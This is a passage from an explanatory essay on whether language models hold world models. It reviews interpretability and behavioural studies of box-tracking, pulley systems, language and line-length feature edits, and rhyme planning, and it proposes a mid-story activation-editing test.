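The researchers also traced how the models add an object to a box. Some attention heads find the earlier mention of the box and pass on a position in the text, roughly "the second item". Heads in later layers then look up the object at that position and raise its score. To test this, the researchers ran the model on a second story, with different objects and the phrases in a different order, and copied activations from that run into a run on the original story. The model then named the objects at the corresponding positions in the original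 story, because the copied activations carried positions rather than names.

The models represent an object's removal with a tag that suppresses the object's word in general, not just for the box it was removed from. A model could therefore fail to mention a jar in Box 3 because someone had removed a jar from Box 2. Tang and colleagues predicted several kinds of mistake from this tag, confirmed that the models make them, and partly corrected the problem by cancelling the tag.

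These results support Marcus's suspicion about changes over time, but a linear probe at one position could miss information stored elsewhere. A transformer can look back at any part of the text, so it doesn't need to carry the contents of every box forward. Gurnee and colleagues make a similar point about Claude. While it read long lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had already read appeared in the lens at any one time. However, Tang and colleagues also tried and failed to read a box's updated contents from the sentences that changed them, which makes it less likely that the models had stored those contents elsewhere.

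Othello-GPT's training rewarded working out the whole board, while these models' training gives no such reward for tracking every box. Othello-GPT was scored on a prediction after every move, and tiles all over the board can affect which moves are legal. In a story, the contents of most boxes have no effect on the next word. Similarly, a harbour office could keep only a log of ships' movements and work out where a ship was when someone asked. Its answers could be as good as those of an office with a chart, but the log would be its only persistent representation of the harbour.

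The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, and they had to answer without writing out any steps. A newer model that listed the contents of each box after every instruction would have a persistent record in its own text that anyone could read.

### Pulleys

Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, adapted an experiment that psychologists use to study how people imagine machines. They gave four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, the drawing code for 810 diagrams of pulley systems and asked for each system's mechanical advantage, which ranged from 1 to 5. Mechanical advantage is the factor by which a system reduces the force needed to lift a weight, so an advantage of 2 halves the force. It depends on both how many ropes and pulleys there are and how they are connected.

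The models were right between 23.1 and 26.1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for always giving the same number. Robertson and Wolff report that the difference is statistically significant. However, the 810 diagrams contain only 30 arrangements, redrawn with different ceiling heights, pulley sizes and rope widths, so the roughly 4,000 trials per model are much less independent than the significance test assumes. The number of pulleys best predicted a model's estimate, which suggests that the models used a rule of thumb that more pulleys mean a greater mechanical advantage.

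Robertson and Wolff then paired each working system with one that had the same parts in random places, and asked the models which had the greater advantage. The models picked the working system with an F1 score of 0.8 (1 is perfect, and guessing gives about 0.5). In a third study, the parts of the false system looked connected but transferred no force to the weight. The score fell to 0.46, no better than guessing. A conference abstract from the same project, *LLMs have “mental” models* (2025), omits the third study and draws a stronger conclusion. It adds that the models' explanations did not reflect the difference between the systems and often described both as connected.

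This evidence for internal models comes from outputs, since Robertson and Wolff did not examine any activations. A model might pick the working system because it represents how the parts fit together, or because the coordinates in the other drawing look irregular. Failures are also hard to interpret, because a system can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability in question, as Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Long drawing code may be one such reason. Researchers could learn more by finding where an open model represents a rope's attachment, editing that representation, and checking whether the estimated advantage changes. The results are weak evidence about current models, because the newest language model that Robertson and Wolff tested dates from November 2024.

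### The same fact in different tasks

An edit that changes a model's output in one task may not change it in another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" along their token directions. When asked which language the passage was in, Claude answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Before the edit, the lens had shown the name of the language about equally often in each task, but only some of the outputs depended on it.

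They found something similar with line lengths. When Claude only had to continue a text and break its lines at the right width, no character count appeared in the lens. When they asked Claude how long a line was, the count did appear, and swapping it for a higher number changed the answer. The same swap didn't change where Claude broke its lines.

After the edit to "Spanish", Claude gives different answers about the passage's language but continues the text in the same language as before. It must therefore represent the language in at least two ways, and changing one does not change the other. Researchers who had only asked Claude about the language would have overestimated how widely it uses the edited representation, while those who had only looked at how it continued the text would have thought the edit had no effect.

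Other representations depend on the position in the text. When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" and "habit" are sometimes active at the end of the first line. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in about half of the poems they examined, and could change the second line's last word by editing them at that position but not at any other. Gurnee and colleagues also cite work by Bogdan and Lindsey, who found that language models represent facts about a person or thing in one format while the text is discussing it and in another once the text moves on. Direct questions access only the first format.

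Training gives some reason to expect this, because it rewards good predictions in each context without requiring different contexts to share a representation. Where a shortcut works, such as linking "Dallas" directly to "Austin", a network can learn it alongside the general method. Most of the world models found in this way are therefore local in Li and colleagues' sense.

Attribution graphs may make a model's mechanisms look less general than they are. Each graph covers a single prompt, and features with different labels may belong to the same mechanism, so Lindsey and colleagues treat the generality they find as a lower bound. They found that some features that help Claude add numbers in sums are also active in quite different texts that call for addition, and that other features represent the same concept in several languages.

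### Isolated features and an integrated model

A sceptic can accept all these experiments and still deny that language models have world models. Marcus requires a persistent, stable and updatable representation of a set of entities. A feature for Texas, a direction for "spider" and a pointer to an item in a list do not together form such a representation. He also claims that language models do everything through mimicry. The swaps count against this claim, because it is hard to see how mimicry alone would make Claude give an ant's number of legs after an edit to one internal concept. But they do not show that a language model keeps a record of several things and updates it as a story goes on. Tang and colleagues looked for such a record and did not find it.

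An edit made partway through a story would be a better test. Suppose a red box and a blue box are in the kitchen. Ann puts a key in the red box, and Tom then carries the red box to the garage. Before the sentence about Tom, an experimenter edits the activations to represent the key as being in the blue box. If the language model has an integrated model of the situation, its answers at the end should change like this:

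| Question | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| What is in the red box? | the key | nothing |
| What is in the blue box? | nothing | the key |
| Where is the key? | the garage | the kitchen |
| Where is the red box? | the garage | the garage |

The language model could place the key in the kitchen only by applying Tom's action to the edited state, so this answer tests the transition. The red box should be in the garage with or without the edit, so asking about it checks whether the edit changed anything else. The experimenter should also let the language model continue the story, in case the continuation doesn't match its answers, as happened with the Spanish passage. To show that the record is stable, she would need to choose long stories with many objects before knowing which ones worked, and report how often the edit failed.

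The text still says that Ann used the red box, however, and the model can attend to that sentence at any time. The Othello researchers had to repeat their edits at several layers for a similar reason. If the answers change only when the experimenter edits the activations for the sentence about Ann, and no later record of the key's position affects them, the sceptic would be right that the language model keeps no updated record of the situation. A defender would have to argue that working out each answer from the text when someone asks is enough for a world model.
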